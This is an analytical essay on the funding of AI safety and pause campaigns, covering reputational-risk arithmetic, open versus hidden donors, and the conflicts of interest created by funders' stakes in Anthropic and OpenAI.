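Irreplaceable launched on 28 August 2026 and says that AI should be paused and placed under public control. It planned student walkouts at more than 100 colleges in October and offered organisers $2,000 a week. Protos' *Effective altruism is back with an 'anti AI' campaign* calls it "ostensibly grassroots" and links it to effective altruism through Ornstein, who became a strategist at Irreplaceable while also working for CAIS. The founder of an AI safety fellowship has said that Irreplaceable came out of CAIS.

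Irreplaceable has not said publicly who is paying. Its privacy page names an Education Fund and an Action Fund but no donors, and its other public pages don't identify them either, according to Protos. The Protos article includes no reply from either organisation. A shared employee is good evidence that the two groups cooperate, but weak evidence of where the money came from.

Paying organisers does not make a movement fake. Trade unions and political parties pay theirs, and the students who walk out are volunteers. People can fairly object if the public believes a campaign is spontaneous when a few wealthy donors planned and financed it. Irreplaceable could settle the matter by publishing a list of its donors.

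| Charge | What the evidence shows |
|---|---|
| CAIS staff founded Humans First | True, according to incorporation records |
| CAIS gave Humans First its first money | True; a strategist for the group said it was a loan |
| Moskovitz paid for Humans First | No evidence beyond earlier grants to CAIS |
| Irreplaceable came from CAIS | Probable, from a shared strategist and one outside description |
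| EA donors pay for Irreplaceable | Unknown; the group names no donors |

### Whether people notice a grant and whom they blame

To justify refusing a worthwhile campaign on reputational grounds, a funder has to assume that people will notice the grant and that they will blame someone besides the campaigners. Both assumptions look fairly safe, although uncontroversial grants cause trouble too.

Protesters try to get into the news, so reporters are more likely to ask who funds them than who funds a mathematics institute. But hostile writers also search old records for ordinary grants. Schachtel reminded his readers of a grant that would have seemed very safe in 2019, Moskovitz's funding for Event 201. In that exercise, officials and experts rehearsed their response to a fictional coronavirus shortly before COVID-19 appeared.

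Moskovitz gave a similar example of how blame spreads. Many people in San Francisco dislike him because they believe he supported Chesa Boudin, the city's former district attorney. He says he never voted for Boudin. In 2019 he funded unrelated work by a group that later backed Boudin. A public statement explaining this helped only slightly.

He had once suggested funding an independent body that would choose its own grants, so that critics could not hold him responsible for them. His team told him this was naive, and he came to agree. The Boudin story supports their view, since the connection there was already about as indirect as a donor could make it. Funders who support campaigns through regrantors or pooled funds should therefore expect critics to trace the money back to them.

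### How large the loss would have to be

Even if people notice and the blame spreads, a grant may do enough good to be worth it. The expected loss that a funder could avoid by refusing is

*n × s × L × a,*

where *n* is the chance that people notice the grant, *s* is the chance that blame then spreads, *L* is the loss if it does, and *a* is the fraction of that loss that refusing would prevent.

Suppose a funder spends $1 billion a year, and a $1 million grant to a campaign would do as much good as $2 million of its usual grants. Funding the campaign instead then gains the equivalent of $1 million in usual grants. Suppose also that *n* and *s* are both 50 percent, and that a scandal would make the funder's other work that year 1 percent less effective, a loss of $10 million. All these numbers are guesses.

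| Assumption | Avoidable loss | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing prevents all of the loss | $2.5M | Refuse |
| Refusing prevents 40% of it | $1M | Either |
| Refusing prevents 20% of it | $0.5M | Fund |
| Refusing prevents 20%, but a scandal costs 5% of the year's work | $2.5M | Refuse |
| Refusing prevents all of it, but the donor has only $20M of other grants to protect | $0.05M | Fund |

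The last row assumes blame spreads no further than the donor's own grantees. If so, a private donor who funds no policy institutes could support PauseAI US at far lower risk than Coefficient could, and the two could reasonably reach opposite decisions about the group. Moskovitz made much the same argument about digital minds. He hoped someone else would fund the work, so that several people would share the effort of explaining and defending it.

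For a large funder, *a* matters as much as the size of the scandal, but people who warn about reputational risk rarely mention it. They usually assume that refusing the grant would spare the funder any scandal.

### Whether refusing prevents the damage

The record since 2024 suggests that refusing to fund controversial work prevents less reputational damage than funders hope. Good Ventures stopped funding invertebrate welfare in 2024, but two years later the White House memo's author still attacked effective altruism over shrimp. The same author put Anthropic's leaders at the centre of the network even though they had disowned the label. Most large AI safety funders have given little or nothing to protest groups, but Trump's allies still called them part of a "Doomer Industrial Complex".

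A funder can't protect its grantees from criticism of their connections by refusing to fund a march, because critics have also attacked some of the field's most cautious organisations. The Stanford Review, a student publication, accused effective altruists of using the Hugging Face attack to build public support for a slowdown. Its targets included METR and Redwood Research, which had jointly published a 91-page technical report on the incident. Redwood does receive money from Coefficient and SFF, and both are public about it. The case against METR rested on personal connections, such as its founder's EA Forum account and a student society she had started in 2015, and the article even discussed the former girlfriend of Redwood's chief executive.

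It also wrongly says that Jaan Tallinn founded and currently leads the Future of Life Institute. He is one of several co-founders, and other people run it. *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026) made a similar case against groups that had warned about AI's harms. The critics seem to choose their targets by where those targets stand on regulation.

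This is some evidence against refusing, but it is limited because nobody can observe what the attacks would have been like if Coefficient had spent millions on blockades. The memo drew on shrimp and philosophers' opinions, and proof of funding for a protest that ended in arrests would have been much more damaging. The "less is less" theory could therefore be right about stunts even if it is wrong about shrimp. Federal agencies are also tracking what they call anti-tech extremism, and officials can do more damage with tax investigations than hostile columnists can.

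For lawful campaigns, the evidence favours a low value of *a*. Critics already describe researchers, lobbyists and marchers as one network, so adding a peaceful group with written rules against lawbreaking gives them little new to criticise. Blockades, however, give them pictures, court records and angry drivers to point to.

### Open and hidden funding

Funders who want to support a campaign without the blame may be tempted to do it quietly, but Humans First shows the danger of this. Helping to start a campaign group is ordinary for a nonprofit, and CAIS could have announced its loan on the first day. The Dossier complained that the group's website left out its founders, and this omission let Schachtel present their names as a discovery. Listing them on the website would have prevented that, though he would still have had grounds to complain.

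Secrecy also contradicts what AI safety groups ask of others. Public First Action lists accountability and transparency as its top AI policy issue, yet it hides the donors behind much of its election money. Transformer called this ironic and noted that the group's opponents also hide donors. Build American AI, which supports the light federal rules that OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz prefer, doesn't disclose its donors either. But a critic who demands openness from AI companies has more to lose from being caught keeping secrets.

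Openness also carries a reputational risk. Encode AI, which helped organise the industry employees' letter in July, publicly disclosed its financial supporters, and The Stanford Review used the list to tie it to effective altruism. But readers learned nothing that Encode had tried to hide, and the group could defend its funding without first having to explain why it had kept quiet.

An organisation with many donors is in an even better position. When The Daily Signal's *AI Claims Political Neutrality* examined the Foundation for American Innovation's funding, the foundation's president, Zach Graves, could reply that no single funder supplied more than 10 percent of its revenue. Two well-known conservative foundations had each given it more than $300,000 a year. A funder can help its grantees give a similar answer by paying for fundraising staff and keeping its own share of their budgets small.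 This does more for their reputation than disguising where the money came from.

Habryka, who often disagrees with Moskovitz, thought that donors who put intermediaries between themselves and work they want to support damage trust in everyone. His objection applies even if the donor's involvement never becomes public. Volunteers at a march deserve to know who is paying for it, and they can't decide whether to accept that person's money if the organisers hide where it comes from.

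### Who funds the political right

Caution can also make AI safety look like one party's cause, which is what funders fear most. In the month Trump returned to office, Todd's list of what Good Ventures had stopped funding included think tanks close to the Republican Party. Many of the field's donors and staff already lean left, as did about 70 percent of effective altruists in a 2024 survey cited by Forlini. If their foundations also avoid conservative groups, their grants will confirm the accusation that the movement is a branch of the Democratic Party.

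An Open Philanthropy grantmaker disputed that the gap was serious. Good Ventures had said that it was not the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre advocacy, but the grantmaker's team could refer those projects to other donors. The grantmaker said that millions of dollars, perhaps tens of millions, were available for them, and that the shortage was of projects good enough to fund, despite years of searching. Critics replied that people on the right had little reason to start such projects when the field's main donor would not pay for them, and that Open Philanthropy knew few of the people who might. Both explanations could be true, since a funder that rarely pays for a kind of work will also hear about fewer good examples of it.

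Groups that do fund conservatives face the opposite accusation. The Bull Moose Project, which supports Trump's agenda, alleged that effective altruists had hired half a dozen Republican-connected lobbyists and firms "to provide them cover", according to the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA*. It also put the movement's spending on left-of-centre politics, lobbying and grantmaking at $5.9 billion over six years. That total is hard to interpret without a breakdown, because grantmaking could include non-political spending, such as on malaria nets.

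A funder can't satisfy both sets of critics, but it can make the second accusation less plausible. Conservatives are more likely to trust a group if conservatives founded it, chose its positions and would keep it going without the grant. Mike Watson of the Capital Research Center, which tracks the funding of left-leaning nonprofits, wrote in 2021 that nothing was inherently wrong with a conservative organisation taking liberal money. The Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* explains that he worried about groups whose positions moved left afterwards. A funder can avoid this by giving general support to people who already hold their views, instead of paying for a message.

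Other donors have begun to fill the gap. In July, Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project* on a new effort to build support for AI safeguards among Republicans. Republicans had by then controlled the White House for eighteen months, and for at least eight of those months Sacks had been telling conservatives that effective altruists had bought the concern about AI.

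## Conflicts of interest and the power of a few donors

According to Transformer, Holly Elmore has publicly accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her group, PauseAI US, "because they serve Anthropic's interests". Some of the people behind the field's largest funders do have money or family in the companies that campaigners want to stop, but it is much harder to show that these ties are why campaigners go unfunded.

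### Ties to OpenAI and Anthropic

In March 2017, Open Philanthropy recommended $30 million over three years for OpenAI, then a nonprofit, and Holden Karnofsky took a seat on its board. Open Philanthropy (2017) expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership, because Karnofsky and another director would oversee OpenAI's safety and governance work. It disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were among its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy had relied heavily on its technical advisers when it judged OpenAI and DeepMind the best organisations to get close to. The write-up doesn't say whether Amodei and Christiano took part in that judgement.

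In *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, Hoffman complained that Open Philanthropy was buying a seat on OpenAI's board, and suspected that this would make it harder for safety organisations to raise money. Funding for the field has since grown about 200-fold, so he was wrong about safety work in general, but groups that oppose AI companies have received little of the increase.

Karnofsky and Daniela Amodei later married. She is now president of Anthropic. He also works there and led the rewrite of the company's main safety policy in early 2026. He no longer runs Coefficient, though much of its reasoning about grants came from him.

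Dustin Moskovitz invested in Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021. Forbes India valued the stake at about $500 million in mid-November 2025. By then he and Cari Tuna had moved it into a non-profit vehicle so that any large return would go to philanthropy. They also wanted, in Tuna's words, to "dispel any perception of conflict of interest". They own no part of OpenAI.

The transfer means the couple can't profit personally, but their philanthropy still can. Anthropic's valuation was $183 billion before fundraising talks in January, according to Fortune (2026), and $1.5 trillion when it went public in November. If the $500 million estimate used the lower valuation and the vehicle has sold nothing, the stake could now be worth around $4 billion, or somewhat less after new share issues. That would pay for about four years of Coefficient's AI grants at this year's rate.

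Jaan Tallinn has also invested in Anthropic, and before that in DeepMind. The OpenAI Foundation has the most direct conflict, because its wealth comes from its stake in OpenAI. A campaign that stopped OpenAI would also eliminate much of the foundation's grant budget.

### The money expected from Anthropic

The value of the seven Anthropic founders' 80 percent pledge has risen fast. Forbes' January estimate of $3.7 billion per founder implied a total of about $21 billion, and the March estimate was $37.8 billion. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* put it at $112 billion at the price of the November share sale. The increase came from a higher share price, which could fall again, rather than from more generous pledges.

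Amodei wrote in January that Anthropic's staff had also pledged shares "worth billions at current prices" and that the company was matching them, NDTV reported. About half of the employees take part in the matching scheme. A forum commenter recalled that early employees could pledge up to half of their equity and that Anthropic added three shares for every one they gave. The commenter thought these pledges were binding, because the shares had already gone into donor-advised funds, but wasn't certain. If they are binding, they are more likely to be honoured than the founders' promise.

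Anthropic has also committed 5 percent of its shares to a new fund, subject to stockholders' approval, according to its *Investing in the public benefit* (2026). The board may add 2 percent each time the company's value rises by half above a baseline. Anthropic says that roughly 20 percent of its shares will now go to the "public good", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock*. Those shares are worth $300 billion at the November valuation. If the 20 percent covers the founders, the staff scheme and the fund, the staff scheme accounts for about $110 billion.

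Most of this money will probably go to other causes, and it may arrive slowly. Many employees can't sell or give away the bulk of their shares until spring 2027, while grassroots groups say they need money within weeks. David Callahan, who edits the news site Inside Philanthropy, told Transformer that the very rich tend to give modestly at first because they are busy. Adam Nash expects AI workers to be quicker, but he runs a company that manages donor-advised funds for Anthropic's staff. If the founders took 20 years to give away their $112 billion and a tenth of it went to AI safety, the field would receive $560 million a year, about as much as all the funders in Manifund's count gave in 2025.

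Pause campaigns may get little of this money. Karnofsky has argued for approaches that let companies do more to reduce risk without slowing down. A commenter on the EA Forum predicted that donors who work in the industry would be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them", and Transformer's reporter thought it reasonable to suspect that PauseAI and MIRI would get little. Neither Transformer nor KSL quotes a founder, an employee or a donor adviser on whether they would fund a group that wants Anthropic stopped, so this is a guess about their motives.

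The new fund has a much clearer conflict of interest because Anthropic owns it outright. A group campaigning to halt Anthropic would have to apply to the company for money. Anthropic also says that none of the fund's equity will pay for lobbying or political giving, so the fund couldn't support much of what PauseAI US does, whatever the group's views.

Individual employees are less predictable, because some may share Jacob Coxon's fears without wanting to resign as he did. If 1 percent of the company's 5,300 employees each gave $100,000 to pause campaigns, they would contribute $5.3 million, around nine times what PauseAI Global has spent since 2023.

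### Testing the charge

If funders turn down pause campaigns in order to protect AI companies, their grants should show a pattern that wouldn't appear if they simply had doubts about protest. The public record allows a few rough checks.

| What the charge predicts | What happened |
|---|---|
| Donors who own shares in AI companies avoid paying for efforts to restrict them | Tallinn invested in Anthropic, and his fund recommended $1.6 million for MIRI |
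| Coefficient also avoids quiet, lawful work that could constrain the companies | It has looked for people to build a company scorecard and tools for checking treaties |
| Doubts about MIRI appear only once there is an investment to protect | Open Philanthropy had published its doubts by 2016, five years before the Anthropic investment |
| Coefficient becomes more willing to fund protest after Moskovitz gives up personal profit in early 2025 | No sign of a change |
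| Donors are readier to fund campaigns against companies they don't own | No public evidence either way |

Tallinn's funding shows most clearly that a stake in Anthropic doesn't force a donor to protect the company. He has the same kind of investment as Moskovitz, yet he pays for work towards a treaty that would end Anthropic's main business. But he leaves the choice of grants to SFF's recommenders, and one of his critics says he does so because of his investments. The same critic suspects that the recommenders are more sympathetic to the industry than they realise. PauseAI US got nothing from SFF's main round in 2024, so Tallinn's example doesn't show that funders judge protest groups impartially.

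In its 2017 grants, Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI eight times as much as MIRI over the same three years. This looks worse for Open Philanthropy at first, but it had strong reservations about MIRI's research, which it found hard to evaluate and thought less promising than other approaches (Open Philanthropy, 2017). It also expected OpenAI to have far more influence than a pure safety group if powerful AI arrived early, and that prediction has held up well. These reasons could be sincere and still have been influenced by the people its leader spent time with.

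Coefficient's interest in treaty verification and company scorecards counts against the idea that it serves Anthropic's interests. Both would make it easier for governments or the public to constrain Anthropic along with its rivals. But Anthropic might welcome both, since it has endorsed a slowdown that binds everyone. A grant for work that Anthropic opposed would be stronger evidence of Coefficient's independence.

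The lack of any change after early 2025 is consistent with the ordinary explanations: doubts about tactics, worry about access in Washington, and too little staff time for small grants. It is also consistent with a version of the charge that friendship and shared outlook matter more than profit, because moving shares into a nonprofit doesn't end friendships.

A shared belief could also produce both the investments and the refusals, without either causing the other. Someone who thinks that careful companies should build advanced AI before careless ones do has the same reason to invest in Anthropic and to turn away people who want to stop it. But such a belief is hard to give up once a donor's money, colleagues and friends all depend on it.

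Even a completely selfless funder might hesitate, because the shares will pay for future grants. Take the earlier example of a $10 million campaign that raises the chance of a pause by 0.1 percentage points, and assume that a pause would make Anthropic's shares worthless. The expected loss on a $4 billion stake is

*0.001 × $4 billion = $4 million,*

so the campaign in effect costs $14 million. This would change the decision only for a grant that was already close to the funding bar. But someone who counts the founders' whole $112 billion as future charity gets an expected loss of $112 million, eleven times the cost of the campaign. That is far too high, because Anthropic could still sell its existing models during a pause and most of the money would never have gone to AI safety. It is also an easy mistake to make for a person who already likes Anthropic. Campaigners can answer that charitable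 money is worth little if the companies that produce it cause a catastrophe.

On this evidence, Elmore's claim that Coefficient serves Anthropic's interests is unproven and probably too strong. The "political reasons" she gave in 2024 suggest a different motive. It is more plausible that ties to AI companies make some arguments feel more sensible than others, without anyone intending a favour. SFF could easily test this by asking its recommenders to declare any investments and relationships, then checking whether those with such ties gave pause campaigns lower values than those without.

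### Vetoes, disclosure and recusal

After Coefficient's staff approve a grant, a donor still has to pay for it. According to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, Good Ventures has no staff, and Tuna, who controls it with Moskovitz, also chairs Coefficient. She therefore has a role both in giving Coefficient's advice and in accepting it for Good Ventures. She doesn't usually talk to grantees, but she and Alexander Berger take a weekly walk to discuss strategy. She told Stanford PACS that she had learned to let the people with the deepest understanding set the direction, even where it felt less intuitive to her.

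Donors in this position rarely have to block a particular grant. When Good Ventures left several areas in 2024, it ruled out whole categories of work in advance. Grantmakers who are short of time will also avoid spending a week on a proposal they expect the donors to dislike. An applicant can miss out on funding this way without anyone vetoing the grant, and outsiders could not count such cases. Tallinn has much the same power at SFF because he can adjust the final amounts, though he would be overruling recommendations that SFF publishes.

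Open Philanthropy disclosed personal ties in its public write-ups until August 2017, five months after the OpenAI grant. It then stopped doing so by default and removed most of the old disclosures from its website, keeping a few that people had already discussed publicly or that were important to the case for a grant. Its *Relationship Disclosure Policy* explains that some of the disclosures intruded unnecessarily on the privacy of staff and grantees. Investigators still had to tell the people approving a grant about any relevant relationship.

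Before it became Coefficient, Open Philanthropy also published a summary of its rules on conflicts. Investigators had to list family, partners, close friends, former employers, mentors and financial interests that might overlap with their grants, and update the list at least once a year. The legal team decided how to handle each serious conflict. It could require the investigator only to tell the other approvers, have an independent reviewer assess the grant, or require the investigator to withdraw. Staff could not trade shares in companies on a restricted list.

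These rules are sensible for stopping someone from giving money to a friend, but they are less suited to Elmore's complaint, which is about grants that were never made. An investigator whose partner works at Anthropic would have to declare the relationship before recommending a grant to a group connected with the company. If the same investigator never opens a proposal from PauseAI, there is no grant to review. In addition, the published rules apply to staff, but the largest investment belonged to a donor.

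Coefficient's move to single sign-off adds to the problem, because fewer people now hear about a conflict before Coefficient makes a grant. A funder could partly fix this by requiring a second opinion whenever an investigator with ties to a company rejects a serious proposal to restrict that company. Such proposals are rare, so this would take little staff time.

### How dependence affects what grantees say

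Coefficient supplies over half of the field's money, so many organisations would struggle without it. Suppose a group with a $5 million budget gets 80 percent of it from one donor, and its director thinks a critical article has a 5 percent chance of ending the grant. Publishing the article would have an expected cost of $200,000, compared with $50,000 if the donor supplied only 20 percent. The director's belief that the donor might retaliate can discourage criticism even if the donor has never punished anyone for it.

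Self-censorship of this kind leaves almost no evidence. The people who criticise Coefficient most openly, such as Elmore and Oliver Habryka, have lost its funding or never had it. They may be bitter or may be the only ones free to speak, and readers can't tell how many grantees privately agree with them.

Transformer is a mild counterexample, because it printed Elmore's accusation even though Coefficient is its main funder, and it told readers about the funding. Its publisher, the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, takes no corporate money from frontier AI companies and currently refuses personal donations from their employees. But a news outlet's reputation depends on printing such things, while a research group can stay silent without anyone noticing.

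In 2017, Open Philanthropy was already worried about grantees depending on it, and was often reluctant to supply too much of any organisation's budget. It was comfortable giving OpenAI so much partly because OpenAI had plenty of other income, which it acknowledged was less true of its other AI grantees. Reluctance meant to protect grantees' independence can therefore favour those that need the protection least, because they are already rich.

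Donations from Anthropic's staff would create a similar problem for the organisations that check Anthropic's work. The company's safety policy requires outside reviewers to have no financial interest in the company. Karnofsky has pointed out that its employees could become a major source of donations to the nonprofits that might do the reviewing. Such a nonprofit's budget would rise and fall with Anthropic's share price, even though it owned no shares.

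METR takes no money from AI companies, their executives, or people it works with directly on major risk decisions, and says it has turned down donations to stay impartial. Epoch AI accepts money from large AI companies. When Transformer checked in March, the Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and MIRI had no published policy on donations from AI companies' staff. It would help even MIRI to have a rule before it is offered a large donation from them, though it might seem the least likely of these groups to soften its views for a donor.

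### Possible remedies

Coefficient has asked for more funders to correct its blind spots. New donors would help grantees speak freely and give rejected applicants somewhere else to apply. But most of the expected new money comes from Anthropic, so the field could gain many donors and become even more closely tied to one company. If those donors also rely on Coefficient's advice, applicants will face the same judgement from each of them. Donors who made their money elsewhere would add more independence per dollar, though each new funder also makes it a little more likely that someone funds a harmful project.

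A funder could give each rejected applicant a short reason and let the applicant decide whether to publish it. Outsiders could then see whether the funder applies the same standard to a pause campaign as to a think tank. This would take scarce staff time, and a biased grantmaker could still give a respectable reason. A funder could also declare its staff members' and donors' financial ties by company, without naming anyone's friends. That would intrude much less on privacy than the disclosures Open Philanthropy removed.

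Selling the Anthropic stake would end the financial conflict completely, which the move to a nonprofit didn't do. But it could be very expensive. If Moskovitz and Tuna had sold in November 2025, their philanthropy might have missed about $3.5 billion of growth. The sale wouldn't have slowed Anthropic, since another investor would have bought the shares. It also wouldn't have changed anyone's marriage, friendships or beliefs, and if those are the real source of bias, divestment would mostly improve appearances.

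A funder can keep its investments and give a separate budget to regrantors, who choose grants on its behalf. One percent of Coefficient's AI giving this year would be $10 million, at least 16 times what PauseAI Global has spent in total. The regrantors would need to have no shares in AI companies and no close relatives working there, and the funder would have to let them make grants it disliked. The donor would still pick the regrantors, so an open application process would make the arrangement more convincing. This is probably the cheapest way to have pause campaigns considered fairly, but critics would attribute any controversial grant to the donor, as Moskovitz's staff once warned him.

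About 2,000 small donors giving $150 a year each would cover the roughly $300,000 that PauseAI US needed annually in 2024. No one donor could threaten its budget or pressure it to go easier on a company. But finding 2,000 donors takes time that a small staff could spend lobbying Congress, and few of them will check the group's claims as carefully as a grantmaker would. A group that depends on small donations also has a reason to make its protests more dramatic, because people give to campaigns they have heard of.
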